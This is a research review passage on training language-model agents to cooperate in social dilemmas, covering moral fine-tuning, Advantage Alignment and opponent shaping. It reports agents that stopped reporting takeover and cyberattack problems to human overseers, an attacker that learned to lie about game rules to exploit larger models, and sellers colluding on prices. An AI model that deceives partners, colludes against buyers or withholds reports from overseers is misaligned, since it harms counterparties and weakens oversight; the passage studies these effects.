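Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They trained one agent to be purely self-interested and another to follow *homo moralis*, a model of moral preference from economics. The second agent's utility, meaning the quantity it should maximise, is

The agent's utility is (1 − κ) × (its expected payoff given how it thinks the other player will act) + κ × (its payoff if the other player acted the same way as the agent).

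The second term is a version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act in the same way. This test also inspired the sentence that Piatti and colleagues added to their fishery simulation. The weight κ (kappa) determines how much the second term counts, and at κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish.

To see how large κ must be, take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and let q be the chance that the partner cooperates. If the agent cooperates, its expected payoff is 2q, and its payoff if the partner did the same would be 2. Its utility is therefore

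(1 − κ)2q + 2κ.

If it defects, it expects 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and mutual defection would bring 1. Its utility is

(1 − κ)(1 + 2q) + κ.

The first utility minus the second is κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1. Cooperation is better only if κ is greater than 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent. A person who gives moral concern 40% of the weight would still defect every time.

The result does not depend on the chance q, because defecting gains 1 point whether the partner cooperates or defects. An agent with κ above 1/2 should therefore cooperate even with a partner who is certain to defect. In this game, a strong enough Kantian preference makes an agent as exploitable as a utilitarian agent.

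### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, the point of indifference in the game above. The formula still usually favoured one option because they varied the payoffs and used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each agent had to state its opening move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection, so it could show conditional cooperation in a single round.

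Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each agent, they generated 400 training examples with different payoffs. Each example described the game, worked through the calculation and ended with the choices that maximised the agent's utility. In 80% of the examples, those choices differed from what other types of player, such as pure altruists, would have chosen. This made it harder for the model to learn another type's preference by mistake.

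The calculations assumed that the partner would behave like people in an earlier experiment. A third of those people opened with cooperation, 28% returned it, and 11% cooperated after a defection. (These were the participants' average expectations of one another, which were close to their actual behaviour.)

Even a selfish player might open with cooperation. In one example, mutual cooperation gave each player 81 points and mutual defection gave each 38, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The second mover had a 28% chance of cooperating after cooperation and an 11% chance after defection. Opening with cooperation was therefore worth an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points, compared with 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for opening with defection. A selfish second mover, however, always does better by defecting.

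Lu and colleagues tested the agents on this game and on two that were not in the training data, a version of the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get only 10 points. The researchers ran each game 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs, and the table shows the averages.

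| Choice | People | Untuned GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: opens with cooperation | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust: shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
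| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested agent changed most clearly, from almost always returning cooperation to never doing so. The moral agent behaved much like the base model but was slightly less cooperative in the dilemma and the trust game, so these results do not show that moral fine-tuning makes GPT-4o cooperate more.

The moral agent did respond to payoffs in a way that GPT-4o did not. In the first set of payoffs, mutual cooperation paid 45 each and mutual defection 15 each, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. If everyone opened with cooperation and then defected in reply, each player would average (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 points, assuming that they moved first half the time. That beats the 45 from mutual cooperation, so even the Kantian term favours defecting in reply. The moral agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time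 here, and GPT-4o did so 90% of the time. (Lu and colleagues' discussion gives 55 and 20 as the middle two payoffs, but their results table gives 45 and 15, and the argument works only for the latter.)

The moral agent can be exploited only on its opening move, because it hardly ever cooperates with someone who has already defected. Untuned GPT-4o was equally careful under the standard prompt, but it kept cooperating after defections when Lu and colleagues gave it the exact instructions from the human experiment.

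The self-interested agent is vulnerable to exploitation because it always cooperates when it moves first. It never reciprocates cooperation, so when it plays a copy of itself, the first mover gets the lowest payoff.

### Beliefs that do not match actions

Lu and colleagues also asked each agent to predict what the other player would do. This is a strong test of whether an agent maximises a utility, because an agent that does should choose the best action given its prediction.

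The self-interested agent failed this test as a first mover. In the first set of payoffs, it predicted that half of its partners would return cooperation and that 47% would cooperate even after a defection. Under those predictions, opening with cooperation was worth 27.5 points and opening with defection about 50, yet the agent cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because many of the games they selected as examples were ones in which a selfish player should open with cooperation. The agent may have learned to always open with cooperation instead of redoing the calculation.

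The moral agent's choices don't always follow from its formula either. In the second set of payoffs, mutual cooperation paid 55 each, mutual defection 20 each, a lone defector 90 and a lone cooperator 10. The agent expected 90% of first movers to cooperate, and it would move second half the time. Defecting in reply to cooperation would raise its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.9 × 35 = 15.75 points and lower the Kantian term by only 5 points, from 55 to 50. With equal weights on the two terms, the agent should have defected, but it returned cooperation every time.

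The ultimatum game produced the largest discrepancies. A selfish responder should accept any offer above 10 points, the amount it would get by rejecting. The self-interested agent always accepted a 60–40 split but never accepted an 85–15 split, giving up 5 points each time. GPT-4o accepted the 85–15 split 54% of the time, so training for self-interest made the model less selfish in this situation.

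The moral agent always offered an equal split and accepted the 85–15 split only 2% of the time. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would offer the unequal split and accept any offer. By their standard, the moral agent behaved less like *homo moralis* than like someone with a strong dislike of unequal outcomes.

Lu and colleagues summarised each agent's behaviour by estimating the value of κ that best fitted all its choices. The estimate was 0.05 for GPT-4o. It was 0.41 for the moral agent, not far from its target of 0.5, and 0.17 for the self-interested agent, whose target was 0.

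These estimates depend on the agents' stated beliefs as well as their moves. When an agent expects others to act as it does, the two terms of the formula are almost equal, so their weights are hard to estimate separately. Lu and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the self-interested agent's unexpected estimate. It applies at least as well to the moral agent, which cooperated in 98% of its opening moves and expected others to do so in 85%. This weakens the increase in κ as evidence of a new moral preference.

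### A model that already cooperated too much

GPT-4o cooperated too much in these games, whereas most work on purpose-built agents assumes that the released model cooperates too little. In the dilemma, it cooperated about three times as often as people did, both when it moved first and when it responded to a cooperative move, and it hardly adjusted to the stakes.

Cooperating regardless of the payoffs could lose points against human players. In the first set of payoffs, 15% of people returned cooperation and 10% cooperated after a defection. Against them, opening with cooperation is worth about 15 points and opening with defection 22.5. In the last set, mutual cooperation was worth 75 points and 40% of people returned cooperation, so cooperating is worth 36 points and defecting about 31. A self-interested player would defect in the first set and cooperate in the last. GPT-4o opened with cooperation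 94% of the time in the first set and 98% in the last.

This is a fault in an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, because the user bears the loss from its generosity. A developer might reasonably fine-tune such an agent to cooperate less, or to make its cooperation depend more on the circumstances. An evaluation that rewards only a higher cooperation rate would give the improved agent a lower score.

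It is less clear whether fine-tuning was necessary. Lu and colleagues first tried describing GPT-4o in the prompt as self-interested or as morally motivated, and it remained highly cooperative in both cases. But they kept the original response format, which limited answers to 20 characters, so the model had no room to work through the payoffs. A fairer test would have let it reason first, or put the utility formula and a worked example in the prompt. They rejected more detailed prompts of this kind because such prompts would hard-code the decision. That objection is reasonable in theory, but it may not matter to a developer who only needs the right behaviour.

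Changing the model had a larger effect than the short prompts. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated close to 0% of the time without fine-tuning, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. If a moral agent had been built from one of them, its cooperation rate could have increased much more.

### Rewards compared with examples

Training with rewards requires only a rule for scoring moves, so the developer does not have to know the best strategy in advance. It also exposes the agent to a partner's reactions. Training with examples requires the developer to solve every game first, but the examples can show the model the reasoning as well as the answer. Lu and colleagues were able to train GPT-4o this way without direct access to its weights because OpenAI offers this kind of training as a service.

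Training with rewards and training on examples also fail in different ways. A principle and a habit can earn the same reward, so the welfare-based agent might only have learned to cooperate every time. A model trained on examples can pick up accidental patterns in how the researchers selected them, as seems to have happened with the self-interested agent's opening move. If the examples use fixed assumptions about the partner, the model also gets no practice in changing its beliefs.

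Rewards seem to work better for teaching some moral preferences than others. *MoralReason* (2025) describes rewarding models for following a moral framework in written dilemmas and then testing them on unfamiliar ones. A utilitarian model's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, while a deontological model's rose from the same starting point to 0.657 after 75 training steps and then declined. Adding up welfare may be easier to learn than recognising which rule applies. Tennant and colleagues' rule avoided this difficulty because it depended on a single past move.

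These results don't show which method is better for cooperation. Tennant and colleagues used a very small model and a repeated game, while Lu and colleagues used a large model and single-round games, and the two groups taught different preferences. Researchers could compare the methods directly by training two copies of the same model toward the same utility, one with the utility as a reward and the other on examples generated from it. The test should include partners who defect, since both kinds of moral agent can look good without them.

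### Cooperation between sellers

In all these games, everyone affected by a decision is also a player. In a market, sellers' pricing decisions also affect customers, who are not players in the game. Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma because both profit if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never make an explicit agreement.

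Lu and colleagues tested their agents in a simulated market of this kind. Each seller pays 1 per unit and sets a price in each of 300 rounds. When a seller raises its price, some of its customers switch to the rival or leave the market. Both sellers charge 1.47 if each chooses its most profitable price given the other's, and about 1.93 if they act as a single monopolist.

We can use Lu and colleagues' demand formula to calculate who gains and who loses when the sellers solve their own dilemma by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sellers' combined profit rises from 44.6 to 67.5 per round, a gain of about 23, while total sales fall from 94 units to 73. The standard measure of buyers' surplus, meaning how much more the goods are worth to buyers than they pay, falls by about 39. Sellers and buyers together are therefore about 16 worse off.

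The researchers tried two prompts. One emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds when both sellers were the same kind of agent.

| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untuned GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
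| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The untuned agents cooperated best by the usual measure, but they were also the worst for buyers. The moral agents set the lowest prices under both prompts, and under the second their prices fell below the competitive price. Each pairing was run at most three times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues say that the moral agents' low prices are consistent with a Kantian preference. But if payoffs mean profits, the formula predicts that a *homo moralis* seller will charge more than a selfish one. The Kantian term is a seller's profit when its rival charges the same price, and that profit is highest at 1.93, the monopoly price that colluding sellers would choose. When κ is 0.5, the equilibrium price is about 1.71.

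The moral agents must have charged less for some reason other than the preference that Lu and colleagues designed. They may have learned a general association between morality and fairness and extended it to buyers, or fine-tuning may have made them less responsive to talk of long-run profit. The low prices were therefore lucky, and an agent that followed the *homo moralis* preference more faithfully might have been worse for buyers. To protect buyers reliably, the formula would have to include their welfare too.

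When a moral agent faced a self-interested one under the long-run profit prompt, it charged 1.68 and its rival 1.66. The moral agent tended to settle on a price and keep it, which let the self-interested agent undercut it slightly and earn more. Buyers still paid well above the competitive price.

Shared rewards can create a similar problem outside markets. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents, which all received the same learning signal from the team's result. This resembles Tennant and colleagues' welfare-based reward on a larger scale, but it measures success at a task rather than points in a dilemma. In tests of collective action, the model's cooperation still varied with the incentives and with whether there was enforcement, so the training did not make it uniformly more cooperative.

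The researchers also tested how the teams treated people outside them. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but during training they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, one involving a takeover and the other a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

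## Training an agent to cooperate and punish: Advantage Alignment

Tennant and colleagues' welfare-based reward produced an agent that anyone could exploit, and their rule-based reward gave the agent no reason to retaliate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) kept the agent's goal selfish but changed how it learns. Their training method, Advantage Alignment, accounts for how partners respond to the agent's treatment of them. Most of the agents trained this way cooperate with their own copies and stop cooperating with partners who try to take everything.

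### Three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The simplest is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The prompt labels the options A and B, so the agent only has to answer with a letter.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth between 1 and 20 points to each player. The values change every round, and both players see all the values. The players state at the same time how many of each item they want to keep. If their claims for an item add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

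Suppose a hat is worth 16 points to Alice and 4 to Bob, a book is worth 4 to Alice and 16 to Bob, and there are no balls. A cooperative player claims only the items it values more, and a greedy player claims everything. Their points are then as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob is cooperative | Bob is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is cooperative** | 160, 160 | 80, 180 |
| **Alice is greedy** | 180, 80 | 100, 100 |

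The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating takes more work because an agent has to compare the values to find the cooperative claim. It has to make the same comparison to tell whether its partner's last claim was cooperative.

Piche and colleagues designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to make conversation necessary. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. Neither player can tell who won without learning the other's hand, so they exchange messages before claiming coins. They do best overall if both tell the truth, the winner claims all ten coins and the loser claims none. The loser is tempted to claim coins anyway, or to lie about who won.

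Suppose a coin is worth 10 points to the winner and 1 to the loser, which would fit the scores reported below. Each player wins about half the time, so two cooperative players average 50 points a round. Two players who always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5.

### Why ordinary training made every model greedy

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat moves that were followed by high rewards. In the ordinary form of this training, each agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. This is a poor assumption when the partner is learning too, and in a social dilemma it tends to lead to defection.

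Defecting always earns more against a partner who never reacts, just as it does in a single round. It can also earn more against a partner who retaliates only mildly. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma above is cooperating and reacts only to the agent's last move. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately. If the partner retaliates, the agent loses 3 points in the next round, or 2.7 if it discounts future points by 10% a round. The partner's chance of cooperating therefore has to fall by at least 2 / 2.7, or 74 percentage points, before a single defection no longer brings a net gain. If the partner is more forgiving than that, the agent will learn to defect during training. Both players learn this at the same time, and once they mostly defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

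Piche and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model family became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with higher average rewards than constant defectors would get, but lost that advantage during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy. The Llama and Gemma models played those games badly at first and moved directly to greedy play.

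In Split No-Comm, the trained agents claimed the maximum of every item, including items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands, but instead of using that information to share the coins, both claimed all ten.

This drift towards greed matters in practice because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to make agents better at tasks. A developer who rewards a negotiating agent for its own results and trains it against another learning agent might remove the released model's cooperative behaviour.

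### Learning with the partner's response in mind

The problem is older than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and how a 2018 method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) changed that. A LOLA agent calculates how its own behaviour will affect its partner's next training update. Researchers were surprised to find that pairs of these agents learned tit-for-tat without anyone programming it. Methods that try to influence what another agent learns are now called opponent shaping.

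LOLA has to simulate the partner's updates, which takes a lot of computation. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to get a similar effect. They assume that the partner tries to increase its own return and chooses a move more often the higher its return.

Under these assumptions, an agent can influence what its partner learns by how it responds to the partner's actions. Suppose the partner shares the coins fairly in round three. If the agent treats the partner well in round four, the partner benefits from having shared and will learn to share more often. If the partner took everything in round three and the agent is still generous in round four, the partner will learn to take everything more often. The agent should therefore help its partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and withhold help after rounds that went badly.

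### The update rule

The method turns this idea into a training signal using a quantity called the advantage. An agent's advantage in a round is the total reward it collected from that round onwards, with later rewards discounted, minus the total it could have expected. A positive advantage means the agent collected more than expected.

Piche and colleagues estimate the expected total by running the same game several times and averaging the points from the other runs. If the agent collected 24 points from round four onwards and the other runs averaged 20 over the same rounds, its advantage in round four is 4. The runs in a group share the same random draws, so an agent dealt poor hands in Trust-and-Split is compared only with agents dealt the same hands, which removes much of the effect of luck. Averaging the runs also means that the researchers don't need to train the separate reward-predicting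 network that many reinforcement learning methods use.

Write A for the agent's own advantage and B for the partner's. In round t, the agent's training signal is

credit = Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …).

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, the agent's own advantage in the current round. The second term multiplies the partner's current advantage by a sum of the agent's past advantages, in which the discount factor γ (gamma) makes older rounds count less. The parameter β (beta) sets the weight of the second term and, in Duque and colleagues' derivation, represents how strongly the partner responds to payoffs.

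Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1. The agent cooperates in round two, which lowers its own advantage to −0.5 and raises its partner's to 2. If round one went badly for the agent, with an advantage of −1, the credit for cooperating is

−0.5 + 1 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × −1) = −0.5 − 1.62 = −2.12.

If round one went well, with an advantage of +1, the credit is

−0.5 + 1 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 1) = −0.5 + 1.62 = +1.12.

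Training makes cooperation less likely in the first case and more likely in the second, although the agent lost half a point by cooperating in both. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have made cooperation less likely in both cases.

The second term also teaches the agent to punish. If the past went badly for the agent and a move hurts the partner, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and training reinforces the move.

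| The agent's past rounds | Effect of the second term if the move helps the partner | Effect if the move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Encourages the move | Discourages the move |
| Worse than expected | Discourages the move | Encourages the move |

The credit applies to everything the agent wrote in that round, so in Trust-and-Split the message before a generous claim gets the same credit as the claim.

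The second term is zero in the first round because there are no earlier rounds. An agent can still learn to open with cooperation, because its own advantage includes the rewards from all later rounds. Once its copies have learned to reciprocate, those rewards make up for what it loses by cooperating in the first round.

The trainer needs the partner's rewards to calculate B, but the finished agent doesn't need them to act. Its weights are fixed, and it chooses its actions from the conversation alone.

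Duque and colleagues prove that the second term is zero when the players are already at an equilibrium, because no available move is then better than expected. The method therefore won't disrupt stable cooperation. It also won't teach two agents to cooperate if they already defect in every round, since mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The method probably depends on starting with a model that cooperates at least some of the time.

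### Results with copies and with greedy partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned to play tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves, and against a constant defector they lost only the first round. With these payoffs, that means scoring 1 point less over ten rounds than they would by defecting throughout.

The agents were somewhat less efficient in Split No-Comm. In the first version of the study, they earned about 86% of what they would have with full cooperation, and a single defection could lead them to keep defecting. In an example from the revised version, an agent punishes one defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation. This difference matters because a forgiving agent recovers more easily from a misunderstanding, but one example isn't enough to tell how forgiving the agents usually are.

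Piche and colleagues trained cooperative and greedy opponents for Trust-and-Split because the players have to talk, which ruled out writing simple opponents by hand. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the greedy agents. To train the cooperative ones, they rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' points, the same formula as Tennant and colleagues' welfare-based reward. The table gives average points per round.

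| Agent | With copies of itself | Against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but scored nearly two-thirds less against greedy partners. Compared with them, the Advantage Alignment agents earned about 17% less with copies of themselves and 50% more against greedy partners. Their score of 26.2 against greedy partners is close to the 27.5 that an agent would get by claiming everything from the start, so a greedy partner gained little by exploiting them.

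Duque and colleagues had seen the same pattern in small neural networks that played a negotiation game. Networks trained on summed rewards did well together, but they never learned to stop cooperating, so selfish networks exploited them.

Which agent is better depends on how many greedy partners it will meet. Let p be the share of greedy agents among its partners, and let all the others be copies of the agent itself. The two kinds of agent then earn

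summed rewards: 49.9(1 − p) + 17.5p

Advantage Alignment: 41.6(1 − p) + 26.2p.

The first is 8.3 points better with copies, and the second, Advantage Alignment, is 8.7 points better against greedy partners. If a share p of partners are greedy and the rest are copies, the two earn the same when 8.3(1 − p) = 8.7p, which gives p = 8.3 / 17, or about 49%. Advantage Alignment earns more only when the share of greedy partners is higher than that.

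This threshold is surprisingly high, and it probably makes Advantage Alignment look weaker than it is. Two of the eight training runs in this game produced greedy agents. If the averages include both, each agent played its own copies, and greedy pairs earn 27.5, then the six successful agents must have averaged about 46 with themselves, which lowers their threshold to roughly 30%. A developer would presumably test the agents and discard the failures before deploying one.

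The share of greedy partners is also likely to change, because other developers have a reason to build exploiters if an agent can be exploited, but would earn more by building cooperators if it retaliates.

### Asking for tit-for-tat in the prompt

If the trained agents mostly play tit-for-tat, a developer might prefer to skip the training and prompt a model to use that strategy. Piche and colleagues tried this in each game. They described the strategy for that game in the prompt, told the model to cooperate first and then match the other player's previous behaviour, and stressed that following the strategy was crucial.

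The prompt worked only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model just has to repeat the last letter its partner played. In Split No-Comm, it has to work out from three claims and six values whether the partner cooperated. In Trust-and-Split, it also has to notice when the partner lied. A model that understands tit-for-tat can still make mistakes at these steps, and every mistake can start a cycle of retaliation.

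This is some of the best evidence in favour of fine-tuning over a scaffold, because both approaches aimed at the same behaviour in the same games, but the scaffold was very simple. A few lines of code could check whether the partner's last claim in Split No-Comm was cooperative and pass the result to the model, leaving it little more to do than in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust-and-Split would be harder, but code could still compare a partner's message with the partner's actual hand, provided the game reveals it. The result shows that a prompt alone was not enough for a small model. A larger model might follow the written strategy without help, so a developer with a stronger model should try the prompt before paying for training.

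### Training an attacker

Testing an agent against fixed greedy opponents shows how it handles only one kind of bad behaviour, and a determined exploiter would look for others. Piche and colleagues therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an attacker against an agent whose weights stayed fixed.

The attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model many times the attacker's size. In Trust-and-Split, the attacker learned to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors, for example by claiming that scissors beats rock, and then asked for the larger share of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted, and its written reasoning covered arithmetic about the coins but not whether its partner might be lying.

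The same deception also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The attacker played poorly at first, began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps and kept widening the gap. The researchers ran this experiment only once because access to the model was expensive. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano was the smallest model in its line, so larger models running at higher reasoning effort might have detected the lie.

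Lying did not appear in the earlier experiment, where two learners told the truth and then grabbed the coins. Lying to another greedy agent gains nothing because that agent claims everything anyway. A lie helps only when the partner believes it and acts on it. A model that is honest and willing to yield is a good partner, but an attacker can learn to exploit it.

The attacker could not exploit the Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate with it instead, because cooperation was the best reply to a partner that returned cooperation and punished greed. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the scores against fixed opponents, because the attacker was free to search for a weakness. It also shows that a retaliating agent can make a selfish partner cooperate without changing the partner's goal.

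The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is less informative about cooperation, because the Advantage Alignment agent had practised Trust-and-Split thousands of times, while GPT-OSS-120B had only a prompt. Practice alone might have taught the agent which hands win and when a message is misleading. To separate the effect of practice from that of the second term in the update rule, the researchers could have tested the attacker on a target that had practised the game without that term and had not become greedy, though ordinary training rarely produces such an agent.

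The attacker may also have had less time against the Advantage Alignment agent. Piche and colleagues report about 12 hours of computing per run against it and 56 per run against GPT-OSS-120B, on a single chip of the same type. The larger model's slower replies probably explain some of the difference. Even so, failing to find a weakness in one training setup does not establish an upper limit on what a better attacker could gain.

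### What the second term adds, and when it fails

During training, the agents played some games against earlier versions of themselves, stored in a buffer. These varied partners might have taught the agents to cooperate conditionally even without the new rule. To check, Piche and colleagues kept the buffer but set β to 0, which removes the second term and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. None of the three runs produced cooperative strategies, so the buffer alone was not enough.

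Too much weight on the second term, set by β, can also make training encourage moves that hurt both players. Suppose the agent's last advantage was −1, and its next move gives both players an advantage of −2. With γ at 0.9 and β at 1, the credit is −2 + 1.62 = −0.38, so training discourages the move. With β at 2, the credit is −2 + 3.24 = +1.24, so training encourages it. Piche and colleagues saw agents learn to lower their own advantages in this way because it increased the product.

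The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greed in each game: 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. The right value varied fourfold across these three small games, so a developer preparing an agent for real negotiations would have no obvious way to choose it in advance. Testing several values against greedy and cooperative partners would help.

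Some runs failed even with a well-chosen β. Two of the eight runs in Split No-Comm and two of the eight in Trust-and-Split ended with the rewards that agents get by always being greedy, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a numerical problem. The software that generated the agents' moves and the software that trained them came to assign different probabilities to the same words, which led to bad updates. The agents' language then deteriorated until they often failed to answer in the required format. Better engineering might fix this, and a failed run is easy to recognise, so the problem may waste computing time more than it poses a danger.

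When the researchers applied the method to Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, all three runs diverged, meaning training became unstable and produced no usable agent. Three runs aren't enough to say whether Olmo is unsuitable or just needed different settings. Still, greedy behavior appeared in every model family they tried, and the method has not yet been shown to work as widely.

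Piche and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each game and tested it only in that game in all their experiments, including those in the appendices. An agent that plays tit-for-tat with hats and books may have learned a general strategy of conditional cooperation, or only how to respond to particular patterns of claims.

### More than two players, and partners who never retaliate

All three games have two players, which makes it easy to know whom to punish. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups:

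credit = Aₜ + βγ × (sum of all partners' current advantages) × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages).

The rule includes the agent's past only once, as a single total that doesn't record who was responsible for it. If one member of a group of five free-rides and the agent has a bad round, the second term encourages moves that hurt any of the other four, and it encourages punishing a contributor as much as punishing the free-rider. An agent might still learn whom to punish from how each partner reacts, but the rule doesn't direct it to.

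Some evidence suggests the method can still work in groups. Duque and colleagues trained small networks to harvest apples in a shared orchard, where apples grow back only if some are left nearby. Five copies of an agent shared the orchard with two agents trained to exploit it. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a selfish baseline agent, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. The researchers picked the best of ten training runs for this test, so a developer should not expect the same score from a single run. Nobody has yet shown that language models can learn this in groups.

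The trained language models also partly exploited partners who always cooperate, which tit-for-tat never does, so they don't fully resemble it. This exploitation follows fairly naturally from the agent's goal, which is still to maximise its own points. Cooperating with copies of itself earns it more points because they retaliate when it defects, but an unconditional cooperator never retaliates.

Whether this is a fault depends on which part of "cooperating better" we care about. The agent's user loses nothing and may gain, but the partner loses, and the pair as a whole may too, because greedy claims send items to the player who values them less. Many released models are generous to strangers, as GPT-4o was in Lu and colleagues' games, so an Advantage Alignment agent might meet many partners it could exploit.

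### The same idea used to exploit

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) shows how far exploitation can go when an agent learns to influence a partner that is also still learning. The paper introduces ShapeLLM and tests it with Gemma-2-2b-it, the same small model that Hailes and Musolesi had used with Tennant to study moral rewards.

One agent, the shaper, plays a series of five games with an ordinary learner, each lasting 20 rounds. The shaper sees the last pair of moves and a running count of all the outcomes so far, such as how often both players cooperated. The learner updates its weights after every game, while the shaper updates its own only after the whole series, based on its total reward. The shaper can therefore learn to give up points in an early game if that teaches the learner to play in a way that earns the shaper more in later games.

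Two ordinary learners playing the prisoner's dilemma both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10. The partner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but it had learned to cooperate with an agent that almost never cooperated in return.

To get there, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. When Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with learners that started out less cooperative, the shapers kept cooperating for longer before exploiting them, but still earned at least 3.95. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce the same effect, so the advantage came from training over the whole series, not just from the extra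 information.

The same method could also produce cooperation. The researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best when both players cooperated, but left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the learner earned 2.86 points a round, compared with 1.00 without a shaper. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, a shaper with unchanged payoffs raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96.

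Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, but found that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. The summed-reward agents lost most of their score in Trust-and-Split because of the same weakness. The shaper's reward has to favor mutual cooperation in particular, because a shaper rewarded only for a high total will cooperate even when its partner exploits it.

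ShapeLLM and Advantage Alignment both train a selfish agent to account for how its partner responds, so the difference in results probably comes from the partners. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents trained with copies that were also learning to retaliate, which made exploitation unprofitable. The ShapeLLM agent trained with a learner that treated it as a fixed part of the environment and never learned to punish it. Developers who use opponent shaping to build a cooperative agent therefore need to choose its training partners as carefully as its update rule.

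ShapeLLM's experiments used only one model, with 2 billion parameters, in two-player games with two possible moves and no conversation. A larger model might notice that it was losing, and one that could talk might negotiate or threaten. But the experiments suggest that if a developer keeps training a deployed agent on its dealings with others, a partner could gradually teach it to stop retaliating. Piche and colleagues' attacker could not test this risk because their Advantage Alignment agent had stopped learning before the attacker began.

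## Better agents or better rules

Tewolde and colleagues argue for changing the rules of a game instead of its players, mainly because a cooperative agent does no good unless someone deploys it. Prosocial prompts and moral fine-tuning depend on well-meaning users and developers, and their effects may not last once people choose agents by how much the agents earn. In the CoopEval calculation, this kind of selection removed GPT-4o when there was no mechanism, but favoured cooperators once repetition, mediation or contracts made cooperation worthwhile.

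Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that the designer of an open marketplace can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions. The designer may not control the agents' goals, but can decide how they meet, what they see and what agreements they can sign.

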